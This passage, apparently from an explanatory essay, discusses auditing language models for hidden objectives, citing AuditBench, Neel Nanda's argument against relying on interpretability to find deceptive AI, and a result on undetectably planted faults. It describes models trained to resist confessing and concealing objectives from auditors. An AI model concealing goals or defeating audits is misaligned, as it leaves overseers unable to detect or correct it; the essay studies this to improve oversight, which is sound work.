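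Inspectors can also combine methods with different weaknesses. If a behavioural test and an internal tool each miss 40% of faults independently, only 16% will escape both. The experiment with 27 versions of one program and the results of *AuditBench* are reasons to doubt that independence. In *AuditBench*, models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing were hard for the auditor, and no tool, internal or behavioural, raised the success rate on them by more than 2.1 points above ordinary chat. Two methods agreeing that a model has a fault is useful evidence, but they may both find nothing because they failed for the same reason.

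Such difficulties led Neel Nanda, who has studied the internals of language models for years, to argue in his 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that current methods leave too much of a network unexplained for a clean inspection to show that a model is not deceptive. He did not think behavioural tests could show this either, and favoured using both as layers of protection. A cryptographic result from 2022 supports his caution by showing that, under standard assumptions, someone who trains certain kinds of network can plant a fault that no feasible inspection will detect.

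One answer to Nanda is that an unreliable method can still find faults. A clue from a feature doesn't have to be reliable if a tester can confirm it by making the model misbehave. This works well for faults like the scepticism about AI laws, which the auditor could confirm by asking the right questions. It works less well for a motive, such as the one Anthropic's tool attributed to Mythos Preview, because no output can show whether the model had that motive.

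Another answer is that even a clean inspection can provide some evidence that a model is sound. In the earlier example, behavioural tests could not lower a 1% chance of a hidden objective if the model concealed it perfectly. If an inspection would detect half of such objectives and raises no alarm, the chance falls to about 0.5%. This gain is modest and does not contradict Nanda, who denied only that inspection could be reliable. The calculation also needs a detection rate, which people can measure only on faults they already know about. With activation oracles, Szablewski and colleagues got an average rate of about 41% for their first models but only about 5% for one group of the imitators. Nobody knows which kind of training produces faults most like those that arise by accident.
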